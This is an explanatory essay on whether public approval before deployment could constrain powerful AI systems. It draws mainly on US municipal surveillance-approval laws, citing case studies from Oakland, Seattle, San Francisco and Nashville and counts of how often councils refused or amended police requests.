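# Can public approval before deployment constrain powerful AI systems?

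## What does it mean for the public to approve a technology before it is used?

Public approval of a technology is any procedure that lets citizens or their elected representatives decide, or help decide, whether it is used. In the United States, the main examples are local. Since 2016, some cities and counties have passed approval laws, which forbid the police and other local agencies from acquiring or using surveillance technology until the elected council has held a public hearing and voted. Campaigners call the model Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). The Wisconsin branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts 26 jurisdictions that have adopted it.

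Some governments and parliaments have convened panels of ordinary citizens who question experts and write recommendations, as in the Danish consensus conference. Others have held binding popular votes on a technology.

Some people have since proposed something similar for AI, that the public or its representatives should approve a frontier model before its release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains and tests it, and often uses it inside the company (internal deployment) before releasing it. The developer then either gives customers access over the internet or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, for anyone to download. The developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

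### From hearing about a plan to being able to stop it

Procedures called public participation differ greatly in how much power they give the public. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the standard classification, which ranks eight arrangements by how much power residents have over the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. At the bottom of the ladder are manipulation and therapy, where officials try to win residents over or correct them. Next come informing and consultation, where officials explain their plans and ask for opinions but need not act on the answers, and then placation, where residents sit on advisory boards but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three middle rungs tokenism. Residents hold power only on the top three rungs, which are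 partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A veto first appears at this level. In Philadelphia, for example, a federation of neighbourhood groups won a rule that planners could send nothing to the city council until they had settled their differences with the residents.

An approval law mixes several of these rungs. Residents get information when the agency publishes its documents, and consultation when they speak at the hearing. The council holds a real veto. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supports the laws, describes them as letting communities say "no," full stop. People have long disputed whether a council's vote is the community's vote. Arnstein held that no Model Cities programme had reached citizen control, because the city council kept final approval in all of them. Daniel Patrick Moynihan had argued that councils do represent their communities.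 Arnstein countered by quoting Adam Walinsky on the Bedford-Stuyvesant district of New York, which had 450,000 residents, one high school and no urban renewal money. The same doubt applies to surveillance, since the people who live under the most cameras may have the least influence on the council.

The ladder does not include a power to revoke approval. This power should be distinguished from a veto because a council has only forecasts before deployment, but a year later it has logs, complaints and invoices. The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) includes a power to revoke. The agency must report each year on how it used each technology, and if the benefits no longer outweigh the costs, or the safeguards have failed, the council must end the use or change the rules. Few cities seem to have copied this. Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police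 Surveillance*, compared the laws of Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco as they stood in early 2022 and found nothing similar in any of them.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out a similar gap in research on participatory AI, which deals almost exclusively with the development phase and rarely considers what the public might do once a system is running. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers an AI counterpart to Arnstein's ladder, ranking arrangements by how much decision-making power a company or government has transferred to a democratic process. At the top level, the company or government hands over a whole domain of decisions to a system of checks and balances, which then decides for itself when and how to consult or vote.

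### Five outcomes that would show constraint

A formal power to reject a technology constrains an agency or a company only if it changes what they would otherwise acquire, build or use. There are five places to look for such a change.

- Refusal: the deciding body votes no and the agency goes without. Secure Justice (2022), in *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, counted one permanent rejection in the seven California jurisdictions that then had approval laws. Secure Justice is an advocacy group that promotes these laws, so it had no obvious reason to play down their bite, although it was also trying to reassure another city that they are workable.
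- Changed terms: the technology goes ahead on conditions. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a body that reviews requests and advises the council, backed a police drone policy in 2020 on condition that the city buy only a drone limited to the capabilities in the policy.
- Withdrawal before a vote: the agency drops a request, or never files it. The same commission indicated that it could not recommend a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Oakland's Chinatown. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and according to Southerland the money went to street lighting.
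- Restraint in use: the agency has the tool and the permission, and uses it less often or for fewer purposes than it otherwise would.
- Later revocation: the council ends a use that it had allowed. IRIS, an immigrant-services organisation that lists local measures of this kind, reports that Mountlake Terrace, Washington, cancelled a contract for licence-plate readers in 2025 before installing the cameras. (These cameras record the plate, time and place of every passing vehicle in a searchable database.) A council can cancel a contract without having an approval law, so a case like this is evidence for the procedure only if a report or vote under such a law prompted it.

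Counting refusals can be a very misleading way to judge an approval law, though most public argument about these laws focuses on refusals because they are easy to count. Suppose a city's police send the council 20 requests in five years, and the council approves them all. If the police had drawn up the same 20 items before the law existed, kept the supplier's standard settings, and met no questions at the hearings, the law changed nothing. But suppose their original list had 26 items. Expecting refusals, they dropped six, including face recognition and a drone for watching protests, and in eight of the others they cut the time for keeping data from a year to 30 days. In that case the law changed 14 of the 26 planned purchases, more than half, even though the council refused none.

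The approval rate can also make a law look more effective than it is. Suppose the police in the first version add four items they do not want, so that the council has something to reject. The council rejects those four and the approval rate falls to 83% (20 of 24), but the law still has not changed anything. Agencies can do the same with amendments, by asking to store data for a year in order to settle for six months.

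Official statistics would not show which version is true. The ACLU model bill requires an annual count of requests submitted, approved and rejected, and of the times the council asked for modifications, but not of requests that an agency withdrew or decided not to submit. Other evidence helps a little. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, said that the council had "easily and unanimously" approved each of the commission's recommendations, and in the same statement credited the commission with a culture of "mindfulness" among staff before they deploy surveillance technology. A manager in the city's transport department said that the required topics made staff and suppliers address points they might have overlooked. These statements suggest that agencies tailored their requests, though Secure Justice collected both to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar system. Berkeley looks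 more like the first version. Its police review commission approved all four technologies that came before it, and Southerland found so little trace of objections in the public record that he treats the city as an example of a rubber stamp.

### The missing counterfactual

To tell whether a procedure constrained anyone, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which we can't observe. Better record-keeping would reduce this problem but not remove it. Southerland concedes that "we may never know" whether police gave up a tool because of the law, a commission's advice or something else. Some comparisons can stand in for the one we can't make, but each has its own weakness.

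The simplest comparison is between one department's use of a technology before and after the law. At an Oakland commission meeting in February 2020, a member of the public said that the police had used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to track phones, dozens of times in 2007 and only three times since the ordinance. That would be a large drop, but the figures come from a speaker at a meeting and compare a single year with a period more than a decade later. New warrant rules or different police priorities could also have produced it.

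Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because the public anger that gets a law passed can itself restrain police. Oakland's council scaled back a city-wide surveillance system after a public outcry, as Secure Justice recounts, years before the city had an approval law. New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after a backlash, though the city's council has no vote on police technology.

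Comparing cities that have a law with cities that lack one avoids some of this. By August 2019, more than 400 US police departments had agreements with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose council had passed an approval law in December 2018, did not. In emails obtained by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2019), Ring's staff pressed the Cambridge police for months to join its video portal, and the police replied that they had to work through items related to the new ordinance before considering new platforms. No request ever reached the council. This is unusually good evidence because the police gave their reason at the time and in private. They may still have used the ordinance as a polite excuse to put Ring off. The United States also has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so most departments without an approval law had no agreement with Ring either.

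Cities also don't adopt these laws at random. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, of five cities where proposed laws had stalled found that three had "strong" mayors who objected. Close ties between police and lawmakers were another obstacle. Police are therefore more likely to have political protection in cities without a law, and they might well buy more technology there whatever the law said. Simply comparing cities with and without a law will tend to attribute some of the effect of local politics to the law.

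The last comparison is between a council's vote and the advice it received. In Seattle, a community working group asked that police use licence-plate readers only for criminal investigations and keep the data for 45 days instead of 90. The final policy restricted access to specific investigations, but the council kept the 90-day period, so the group had no veto. It may have had some influence, but the council need not explain its decisions, and a member of the group told Southerland that the council often did not accept its recommendations. Advisers' influence is easiest to see when the council sides with them against the police, because a vote on which everyone agrees gives little evidence of who influenced whom.

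### Three tests for the body that decides

If a procedure's results are hard to measure, we can still check whether it has features that would make constraint likely. *The Institutional Design of Community Control* (Rahman and Simonson, 2020) derives three tests from campaigns for local control over policing and urban development.

One question is whether the body has power over the decision or only input into it. Rahman and Simonson treat this as a continuum, from a board whose advice anyone may ignore to one whose decisions nobody can review. They also ask whether that power covers anything that matters to how a city distributes resources. Exceptions also affect how much power the body has. Detroit's ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology, but it makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", and *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026)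 notes that the police determine what qualifies.

The composition test covers who sits on the body, who chose them, and whether they are independent of the people they oversee. Rahman and Simonson care most about groups that have historically had little power. In Oakland, for example, campaigners wanted people with criminal records to have priority for seats on a police review board, while officials asked for "relevant experience", which tends to exclude them. When Southerland examined San Francisco's surveillance advisory board, only one of its eight members came from outside city government. A well-chosen body may still lack the capacity to do its job. Seattle's working group was more representative, but its members were unpaid volunteers, and the file on patrol-car plate readers alone ran to 353 pages.

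Another feature is when the body acts. It has more options if it acts early, before other decisions have fixed most of them. Rahman and Simonson observe that officials often trade one of these features against another. In 2016 Detroit adopted a rule that gave neighbourhood councils an early say on every large subsidised development in the city, but their role was advisory. Campaigners had sought binding negotiations and failed to get them.

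An approval law is well timed when police want new equipment, because the vote comes before the purchase, but less so for equipment they already own. San Francisco's police listed 44 surveillance technologies, and more than two years after the ordinance passed, only two had an approved policy. The law let the police keep using the rest while they waited. A vote on whether to release a finished frontier model would also come fairly late, since by then the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model inside the company.

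## How does a surveillance approval law work?

The EFF counts the ordinance that Santa Clara County, California, passed in June 2016 as the first surveillance approval law, although Seattle had required a council vote on some surveillance equipment since 2013. The county's board of supervisors voted 5–0 for the ordinance, over resistance from the district attorney and especially the sheriff. Its sponsor, Joe Simitian, complained that for years the board had paid for surveillance equipment without asking what information it collected, who would have access or how anyone would notice misuse. The law banned no technology, but it required officials to answer those questions before buying surveillance equipment. According to the county's *Cutting-edge surveillance ordinance approved for County of Santa Clara*, Simitian also argued that a good law would build public support for surveillance where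 it was appropriate.

Campaigners had supplied the template in a model ordinance from the ACLU of Northern California (2014), which already combined an impact report, a use policy and a vote. The national ACLU then took the idea to 11 cities, as it announced in *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. Its partners ranged from the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. In *Privacy Localism*, Rubinstein argues that the turn to local law came partly because Congress and the state legislatures failed to act.

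Oakland contributed a standing commission. In 2008 its port received a federal security grant that helped pay for the Domain Awareness Center, a hub meant to gather and analyse data from cameras, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, as KQED reported. After protests, the city council confined the centre to the port in early 2014 and ruled out face recognition, plate readers and data storage. It also appointed a temporary citizens' committee to write a privacy policy for what remained, as the commission's first chair recounts in ACLU of Northern California's *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork*. The committee later drafted rules for a police thermal-imaging camera in two meetings, and city staff cited that speed as a reason to make the committee permanent. The council passed its *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015)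 in January 2016.

### One request, from grant application to review vote

The ACLU model bill sets out the procedure in the most detail. Suppose a city's police want 50 licence-plate readers on its main roads. Such readers store plates for later searches. They can also check each plate immediately against state databases, as Oakland's do, according to a City Council resolution.

Under the model bill, the police need the council's approval before they apply for a grant to pay for the cameras. The procedure starts this early because police can get equipment without going through the city budget. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by the civil-liberties group Restore the Fourth, lists homeland-security grants, a federal programme that hands over military equipment for the price of shipping, and private foundations that buy equipment and lend it to the police. The model bill therefore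 also requires a vote before an agency borrows a tool, accepts one as a gift or agrees to share data.

The police then write two documents. The impact report explains how the readers work, their purpose, their cost and how the police will choose the locations. It must also identify possible harm to civil rights and specific measures to prevent it. The use policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, identifies who will check compliance, and explains why the police need to keep the data for the proposed period. Both documents are legally enforceable, so the police must keep a promise to delete data after 30 days.

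If the police want to share license plate data, the policy must name the agencies that will receive it. It must also show how the police will follow a federal standard that lets agencies keep criminal intelligence only on people they reasonably suspect of a crime. This standard fits plate readers poorly because they record every driver. A council that applied it literally could hardly let other agencies search the whole database, though the police might argue that a list of passing cars is not criminal intelligence.

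Both documents must be on the city's website for at least 21 days before the hearing. This is shorter than the 30 days Davis, California, requires, and the 2014 model ordinance required agencies to submit their documents 45 days ahead. Residents can testify in person, in writing or online, and the council can ask the police for revisions before it votes.

Oakland added commission review of individual requests, which the model bill lacks. The bill's advisory committee only gives the council general guidance once a year. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires the police to tell the commission's chair before they seek money for a new tool, and to submit both documents later. The commission then recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the use policy. The police must show the council any changes the commission proposed, even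 ones they disagree with. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the police can go to the council without one.

Under the model bill, the council may then approve the readers only if it finds that their benefits outweigh their harms and price, that people's rights and liberties will stay protected, and that the police will not use them in ways that discriminate, target people for their views or have a disparate impact on any group. The first condition is left almost entirely to the council's judgement, since the bill gives no method for weighing recovered cars against a record of everyone's movements.

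The rule on disparate impact, as written, is much stricter because it covers any harm that falls disproportionately on a protected group, whatever the police intended. Police tend to put surveillance equipment in areas they regard as high-crime, and Restore the Fourth notes that these overlap heavily with where Black people, Indigenous people and other people of color live. A council that applied the rule literally might have to refuse many ordinary requests, unless it found that the equipment did no harm.

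Oakland's council must instead find that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. This test seems easier to argue about at a hearing because opponents can propose a specific alternative, such as better street lighting. The Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) requires a vote but sets no test for approval.

If the council approves the readers, the police must publish a report within a year, and every year after that. It covers how they used the readers, where the cameras were (by census tract), who received the data and on what legal basis, as well as complaints, breaches of the policy and costs. They hold a public meeting about it within 30 days. The council must then vote on whether the readers still pass the original test.

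At least two places have a similar review vote. In Yellow Springs, Ohio, the council must hold a hearing within 60 days of the report and then decide whether each technology still meets its standards. Oakland's ordinance requires the council to revisit its cost-benefit finding after each annual report, and if it sets that finding aside, the city must stop using the technology. The comparison of four cities that found no such power in Oakland seems to omit this clause.

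### Tools already in use, emergencies and lawsuits

A rule that covered only new purchases would not apply to the cameras a city already has. The ACLU campaign therefore opposed "grandfathering", or exempting tools already in use. Under its model bill, an agency has 120 days after the law takes effect to seek approval for each existing tool. If the council has not approved the tool within 180 days of the submission, the agency must stop using it. Existing plate readers could therefore run without approval for at most 300 days after the law takes effect.

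Surveillance approval laws differ in who benefits from delay. Under the model bill, the police lose an existing tool if the council does nothing. In San Francisco they keep it until the council votes, and in 2025 the city's auditors still counted 31 such tools without an approved policy. Oakland has the same rule, except that the city must stop using a tool if the commission misses its 90-day deadline and the council then fails to approve the tool within four meetings. Seattle's ordinance required each department to submit at least one existing tool a month, which keeps departments from stalling, but it sets no deadline for the council.

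Under the model bill, city staff may depart from the approved policies only during a declared state of emergency. Many city laws are looser. San Francisco lets an agency use an unapproved tool when someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the agency must stop within seven days and report to the council within 60 days. Yellow Springs allows four days and requires notice within ten. Some cities extend the exception to property damage. The EFF opposes this because police facing a large protest can always say that property is at risk.

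Oakland has a separate exception for gatherings of at least 10,000 people that might attract national media attention and where the police have reason to expect an emergency. A big demonstration could qualify, so the police might be able to skip the vote on the kind of use that residents worry about most.

Enforcement depends largely on lawsuits. Under the model bill, anyone can sue over a violation without having to show that the police watched them, and the city pays the legal costs of those who win. The city may not use illegally collected data as evidence, and a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,500. Oakland also lets people who were unlawfully surveilled claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater.

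The right to sue is much narrower in Seattle. People can sue only if the city surveilled them and injured them through a material violation, and only after giving the city 90 days to respond and correct the violation. San Francisco requires 30 days' notice. These notice periods spare a city from lawsuits over a late form, but the EFF argues that they encourage agencies to ignore the law until someone threatens to sue. Injury from plate readers is also hard to prove, because drivers rarely know which cameras recorded them or who searched for their plates.

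### How five cities divide the work

| City | Who reviews a police request | Who decides | How the public takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Privacy Advisory Commission: nine unpaid members, at least six of them residents | City council, after considering the commission's advice | Commission and council meetings |
| San Francisco | Under the 2019 law, a technology committee of 13 officials and two members of the public | Board of Supervisors (the city's council) | Documents online at least 30 days before the board meets |
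| Seattle | Working group that assesses effects on privacy and civil liberties | City council | At least one community meeting before the request |
| New York City | The police themselves, after public comment | Police department; the council has no veto | 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner |
| San Jose | Digital Privacy Office | The office for low and medium risk; the council also reviews high-risk uses | Online comment for medium and high risk, plus meetings for high risk |

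Oakland's commissioners must have shown an interest in privacy through their work, civic activity or advocacy. None may hold elected office or have a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment. Under the ordinance, the commission is also meant to include people with different skills, among them a current or former police officer who has worked with such equipment. The mayor appoints the members and the council confirms them, so the commission is only partly independent of the politicians it advises.

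San Francisco gave the same job to an existing committee made up mostly of department heads. The EFF notes that such officials may hesitate to turn down an allied agency, but that paid officials may also have more time than volunteers to study a proposal. The city loosened this process in 2024. An amendment removed the committee's duty to receive impact reports and write the policies, and Proposition E, a ballot measure, lets police use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy.

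New York's law is weaker in a more basic way, because the city charter gives the council no power to deny the police a surveillance technology. The police must publish their policies and take comments, which count as informing and consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

San Jose differs from the other four because its procedure depends on risk. Staff look at whether a use would help people or punish them, how sensitive or identifying the data are, and how much notice or consent people get. The privacy office can approve a low-risk use without a written plan. A medium-risk use needs a plan and online public comment. For high-risk uses only, staff also hold meetings with residents and send the proposal to the city manager and the council. Police plate readers would probably count as high-risk, because they help catch offenders, they identify vehicles, and drivers get little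 notice.

The San Francisco Controller's Office (2025), in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, recommended that San Francisco explore this model. Under the city's current law, a device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition. San Francisco had assigned one full-time employee to run that process, while San Jose's privacy team had four full-time employees and one part-time. Grading by risk would let a council spend its time on the serious cases, but staff would decide which cases are serious, and the council would never vote on a dangerous tool that staff had rated medium-risk.

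### What counts as surveillance technology

These procedures apply only to tools that meet the law's definition of surveillance technology. Seattle's 2013 law covered equipment "capable of" capturing or recording data. In 2016 residents objected when they learned that the police had acquired Geofeedia and Babel Street, which monitor social media. The law didn't cover them because they were software. The 2017 ordinance added software but narrowed the definition to devices and programs "designed or primarily intended" for surveillance.

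The model bill combines the broader parts of both. It covers hardware or software that can collect, analyse or share information that someone could link to a person or group, and it names predictive policing and programs that combine data from several sources. Read literally, this would include every office laptop, so the bill exempts routine office equipment that nobody will use for surveillance.

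The wording of a law's definition of surveillance technology matters most for general-purpose software. Suppose a transport department buys a video program to count cyclists, and the program can also follow a person in a red coat from camera to camera. The model bill would require a vote. Seattle's ordinance might not, because the program's main purpose is counting. Oakland's definition also includes tools "used" for surveillance, so it should apply once the police start using the program to follow people. But Oakland excludes police records systems, and Seattle exempts body-worn cameras and cameras in police vehicles from the approval process.

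Someone also has to apply the definition. In Seattle, city staff do this and send the council a list every quarter. The council can overrule them. The City of Seattle's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) left out requests for "standard software" as inapplicable. This saves time, but a surveillance function inside a standard package could be missed.

Updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the supplier of the 50 plate readers adds a search by car colour and bumper sticker. The cameras stay the same, but the police can now look for a car without knowing its plate. Seattle requires an updated impact report for any "material" change in surveillance capabilities, though not for routine patches. If a security patch adds new functions, the city can install the patch but generally can't use those functions until the council approves them. The model bill requires a new vote if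 an agency uses an approved tool for a new purpose or in a new way. Both rules depend on someone in the department noticing the change and judging it important enough to report.

Councils may not know what they are approving. When Seattle's working group reviewed a police camera pilot, it called software that recognises objects and clothing a "slippery slope". The Urbanist also reported a concern that it would be hard to find out whether the software had capabilities missing from the police's report. Seattle's ordinance requires a description of reasonably foreseeable capabilities beyond the proposed use, but the department writes it, presumably relying on what the supplier says.

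Even people who work with these laws can overlook the algorithms inside the tools. Seattle's ordinance is the main case in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, by Young, Katell and Krafft. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the city staff who implemented the ordinance did not regard any of their surveillance technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognise faces. The staff concentrated on data collection and privacy. For a plate reader, that would mean asking how long the police keep the data and who can see it, but not how often the software misreads a plate and sends officers after the wrong car. Oakland's impact report comes closer to covering such errors, because it must describe the algorithm and any known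 failures of the technology elsewhere.

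## How often did city councils refuse or change what police asked for?

Councils with approval laws have very rarely refused a police request outright, but they have often changed the terms. There seems to be no complete count of the requests that councils approved, amended or refused, or that police withdrew. The partial counts cover different years, and some count technologies while others count policies.

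In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, Fidler (2020) looked at whether anyone was applying the laws. She found active oversight in seven places. Four of them (Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis and Seattle) had approved something, and the other three (Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco) had so far only produced reports. Four smaller places showed no activity: Somerville and Lawrence in Massachusetts, Palo Alto in California, and Yellow Springs in Ohio. Fidler thought their police might not have wanted anything that needed a vote. The laws in New York and Madison, Wisconsin, were too new to judge, and she could not tell from public documents whether Nashville was applying its law.

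A few months later, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) reviewed 15 laws in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, written for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group. They also thought it was too early to judge the laws' effects. In Cambridge, the council had not yet voted on the tools police already used, and one of its committees had asked for more evidence about several of them. The committee wanted to know how many arrests had followed alerts from ShotSpotter, a system of sensors that detects gunfire, and how many gunshots reported by residents the system had missed.

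The closest figure to a refusal rate comes from *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, the advocates' tally, which found one permanent rejection in seven jurisdictions by January 2022. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions had about ten policies each. One rejection out of roughly 190 is about half a percent. This estimate is crude because it adds types of technology to policies, and some of the policies may still have been waiting for a vote. The tally also found that no governing body had ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already had. Darren Pytel, the police chief of Davis, said that his council had approved "most of what we've asked for" and that the real goal was disclosure.

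| Place | Date of count | Approved | Refused | Changed, sent back or withdrawn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | September 2021 | 8 police technologies, out of 17 on the city's list | None | Access to plate-reader data limited to specific investigations | Southerland |
| Berkeley | Early 2022 | 4 of 4, by the police review commission | None | Little on record | Southerland |
| San Francisco | Early 2022 | 2 of 44 police technologies | None reported | None reported | Southerland |
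| Oakland | December 2020 | 7 technologies | No count | Several policies amended; one camera grant withdrawn in 2021 | DeGroff and Cahn; Southerland |
| Bay Area Rapid Transit | 2020 | Technologies approved at two board meetings; 7 in use | None reported | None reported | DeGroff and Cahn |
| Cambridge | Early 2021 | Decisions pending, including on 26 police technologies | None reported | Committee asked for more data | DeGroff and Cahn |
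| Seven California jurisdictions together | January 2022 | No total | 1 | Several sent back; policies usually amended | *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* |

The last row overlaps with the rows for Berkeley, San Francisco, Oakland and the transit system, so adding up the numbers would count some cases twice. An approval rate of 100% can be based on very few decisions, as in San Francisco, where only two police policies had reached the board.

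### Were the amendments restrictions?

Amendments are much more common than refusals, but not all of them limit surveillance. Oakland's commission added some that do. When it reviewed the police's live-stream cameras, it required officers to give written notice whenever they used the cameras to observe legally protected activity, such as a demonstration. It also required fire inspectors to get consent before photographing the inside of a property.

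The commission's changes to the body-camera policy, by contrast, would increase recording. It asked for instant activation and a longer buffer, which saves footage from before an officer presses record. Berkeley's commission similarly recommended requiring officers to record unless exigent circumstances prevent it. People who want a check on police violence may well welcome more recording, but these amendments do not limit surveillance.

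Oakland's drone policy is a mixed case. DeGroff and Cahn report that the council approved it in December 2020, after debates at three commission meetings, and kept both the commission's limit on what the drones could do and its ban on police buying drones with the city's own money. The commission gave the economic downturn, not privacy, as its reason for the ban. The ban may not have restricted the police much, since police often get such equipment through grants.

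### What Southerland found in four cities

The most detailed study of these outcomes is Southerland's *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (UCLA Law Review, 2023). He chose Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because they were the only four of the nearly two dozen places with such laws that had an advisory body like the one in the ACLU's model bill. He read minutes, police reports and press coverage, and interviewed people involved, including two members of Seattle's working group and the chair of Oakland's commission.

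He found two benefits. One is transparency, at least when the police comply. A member of Seattle's working group learned through the law that the city's transport department was monitoring the locations of cars and people by picking up WiFi signals from their devices. The department used the data to manage traffic, but the public had not known how much the department could monitor. The other benefit is that cities can limit or ban particular tools, and all four have banned at least one.

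But Southerland found that councils could ignore their advisers and that police could ignore the rules with few consequences. Apart from the bans, he saw "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping any police technology. Police in these cities kept using most of their existing tools, now with official approval.

We can't tell from his method how many requests the laws changed, because minutes record objections raised at meetings but not those that staff settle beforehand. He also picked the cities with the most developed advisory systems, so places without a commission may well do worse. He wants police to lose these tools altogether. A shorter retention period is a small gain by that standard, but someone who mainly wants sensible rules might rate it more highly.

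When the study was done, the four cities had mostly been reviewing tools that their police already owned. Southerland suspects that it is easier to approve one of those than to block a new purchase. If he is right, refusals might become more common as cities finish reviewing the existing tools.

### Bans and a withdrawn grant

Councils can ban a technology without an approval law, so the bans are weaker evidence that such laws constrain police than they may appear. DeGroff and Cahn list 13 places, including the state of Massachusetts, that had banned or restricted face recognition. Only four of them (Berkeley, San Francisco, Cambridge and Somerville) are also on their list of places that regulate the purchase and use of surveillance technology in general. Fidler's longer paper, *Local Police Surveillance* (2020), observes that cities have generally banned face recognition through ordinary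 legislation, even where they already had an oversight body.

According to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, the face-recognition bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley were pre-emptive, not responses to a proposal. They may still have had some effect. Berkeley officials said they had never sought or used face recognition, but public records showed that the city had acquired it before the ban. The police chief later told officers in an order that the ban covered Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition service.

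Oakland's ban on predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, is more closely linked to the approval process. In June 2020 the commission was reviewing a tool for producing crime-analysis reports when it discovered that the tool had a predictive function. The next month it proposed banning predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. The council voted for the bans in December and gave them final approval in January 2021. Without a commission to read the documents, the council might never have learned of the predictive function. It is less clear that the police lost anything they had been relying on.

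The Chinatown cameras are a better example of a project that would probably have gone ahead otherwise. The Oakland Chamber of Commerce had proposed the $75,000 grant, and the police would have had access to the footage. Commissioners called the plan "anathema to the goals of transparency and public oversight". According to Southerland, the argument lasted several meetings before the sponsors withdrew the plan in mid-2021. The commission only advises, so the sponsors could still have gone to the council. Presumably they expected to lose there or did not think the fight worthwhile.

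### Plate readers in Oakland and Nashville

Oakland's commission began reviewing the police's licence-plate readers in March 2019. In February 2021 it advised the council to ban them for two years, largely because the police had not done the required audits and reports. That October it added that officers made most of their searches within 48 hours of a camera recording the plate, although the department kept the data for two years. It also said it had reviewed each instance in which police had used the readers and found only one where they had been instrumental in solving a crime.

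The council never adopted the two-year ban. It sent the matter back to the commission in May 2021, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee tentatively rejects license plate readers* (2022). Its public safety committee sent it back again in September 2022, with two members in favor, one abstaining and one absent. The police chief, LeRonne Armstrong, called the situation an impasse.

A month later the council let police keep using the plate readers under an amended policy. Council member Sheng Thao had negotiated it with Armstrong and the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, who both welcomed the deal in City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022). Hofer praised its "meaningful guardrails", though the announcement did not specify them. The city's privacy officer, Joe DeVries, told KALW in *Oakland City Council vote allows for continued use of automated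 license plate* (2022) that plate readers were harder to judge than other tools because "you're gathering data on everybody who drives past that car".

The commission's advice to stop using the readers had therefore become a set of conditions on their use, three and a half years after its review began. The police kept using the readers throughout, because Oakland lets an agency keep using an existing tool until the council votes. The delay was a defeat for anyone who wanted the readers gone, but the threat of a ban may have helped the commission negotiate better rules.

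In Nashville, delay worked against the police because the law required the council's approval before they could deploy license plate readers. The debate began in early 2021 over a proposal that a council member sponsored and the police supported. Immigrants' rights groups, racial justice campaigners and the city's police oversight board took part. The council shelved a bill in April and put off a vote in September, and the oversight board came out against the readers in December. A count of refusals would include none from Nashville that year, even though the police went the whole year without the approval they wanted.

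The two cities suggest that what happens while a council hesitates can matter more than its final vote. A split or nervous council will often postpone, which is close to approval if the police already have the tool and close to refusal if they don't.

### Oakland's Flock vote in 2025

After the 2022 compromise, Oakland's privacy commission itself backed a policy for roughly 300 new plate readers from Flock Safety, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Oakland privacy commission backs use of new ALPR system*. In 2025 the police proposed a two-year, $2.25 million package covering 290 Flock plate readers and 40 new pan-tilt-zoom cameras. It would also connect privately owned security cameras to the police network and send the data to an online database run by Flock.

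This time the commission voted 4–2 against, citing privacy. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants, or people who had come to California for abortions or gender-affirming care. Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned soon after. Local News Matters reports that they blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the commission and the council.

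In November the council's public safety committee split 2–2. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, and the vast majority opposed the contract, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The rules committee then sent the proposal straight to the full council, although the usual next step would have been to bring an amended version back to the public safety committee. The move surprised many, according to Piedmont Exedra. On 16 December, after hearing 145 speakers, the council approved the contract 7–1. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

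The council had overruled its commission, but it changed the contract's terms. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, and Charlene Wang, who had voted yes, proposed amendments together. These added safeguards to stop Flock from sharing data with agencies outside California and required five independent compliance audits over the two years. Brown then voted for the contract. The amendments appear to have been her condition for voting yes, although the proposal would have passed without her vote.

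It is hard to say how much the approval law contributed to this. A contract of this size would probably have come before the council anyway, and members could have demanded audits without the law. The law did give opponents an official recommendation to cite and an extra set of public meetings. It also gives the commission a continuing role, and in June 2026 the commission reviewed the police's annual report on the plate readers for 2025.

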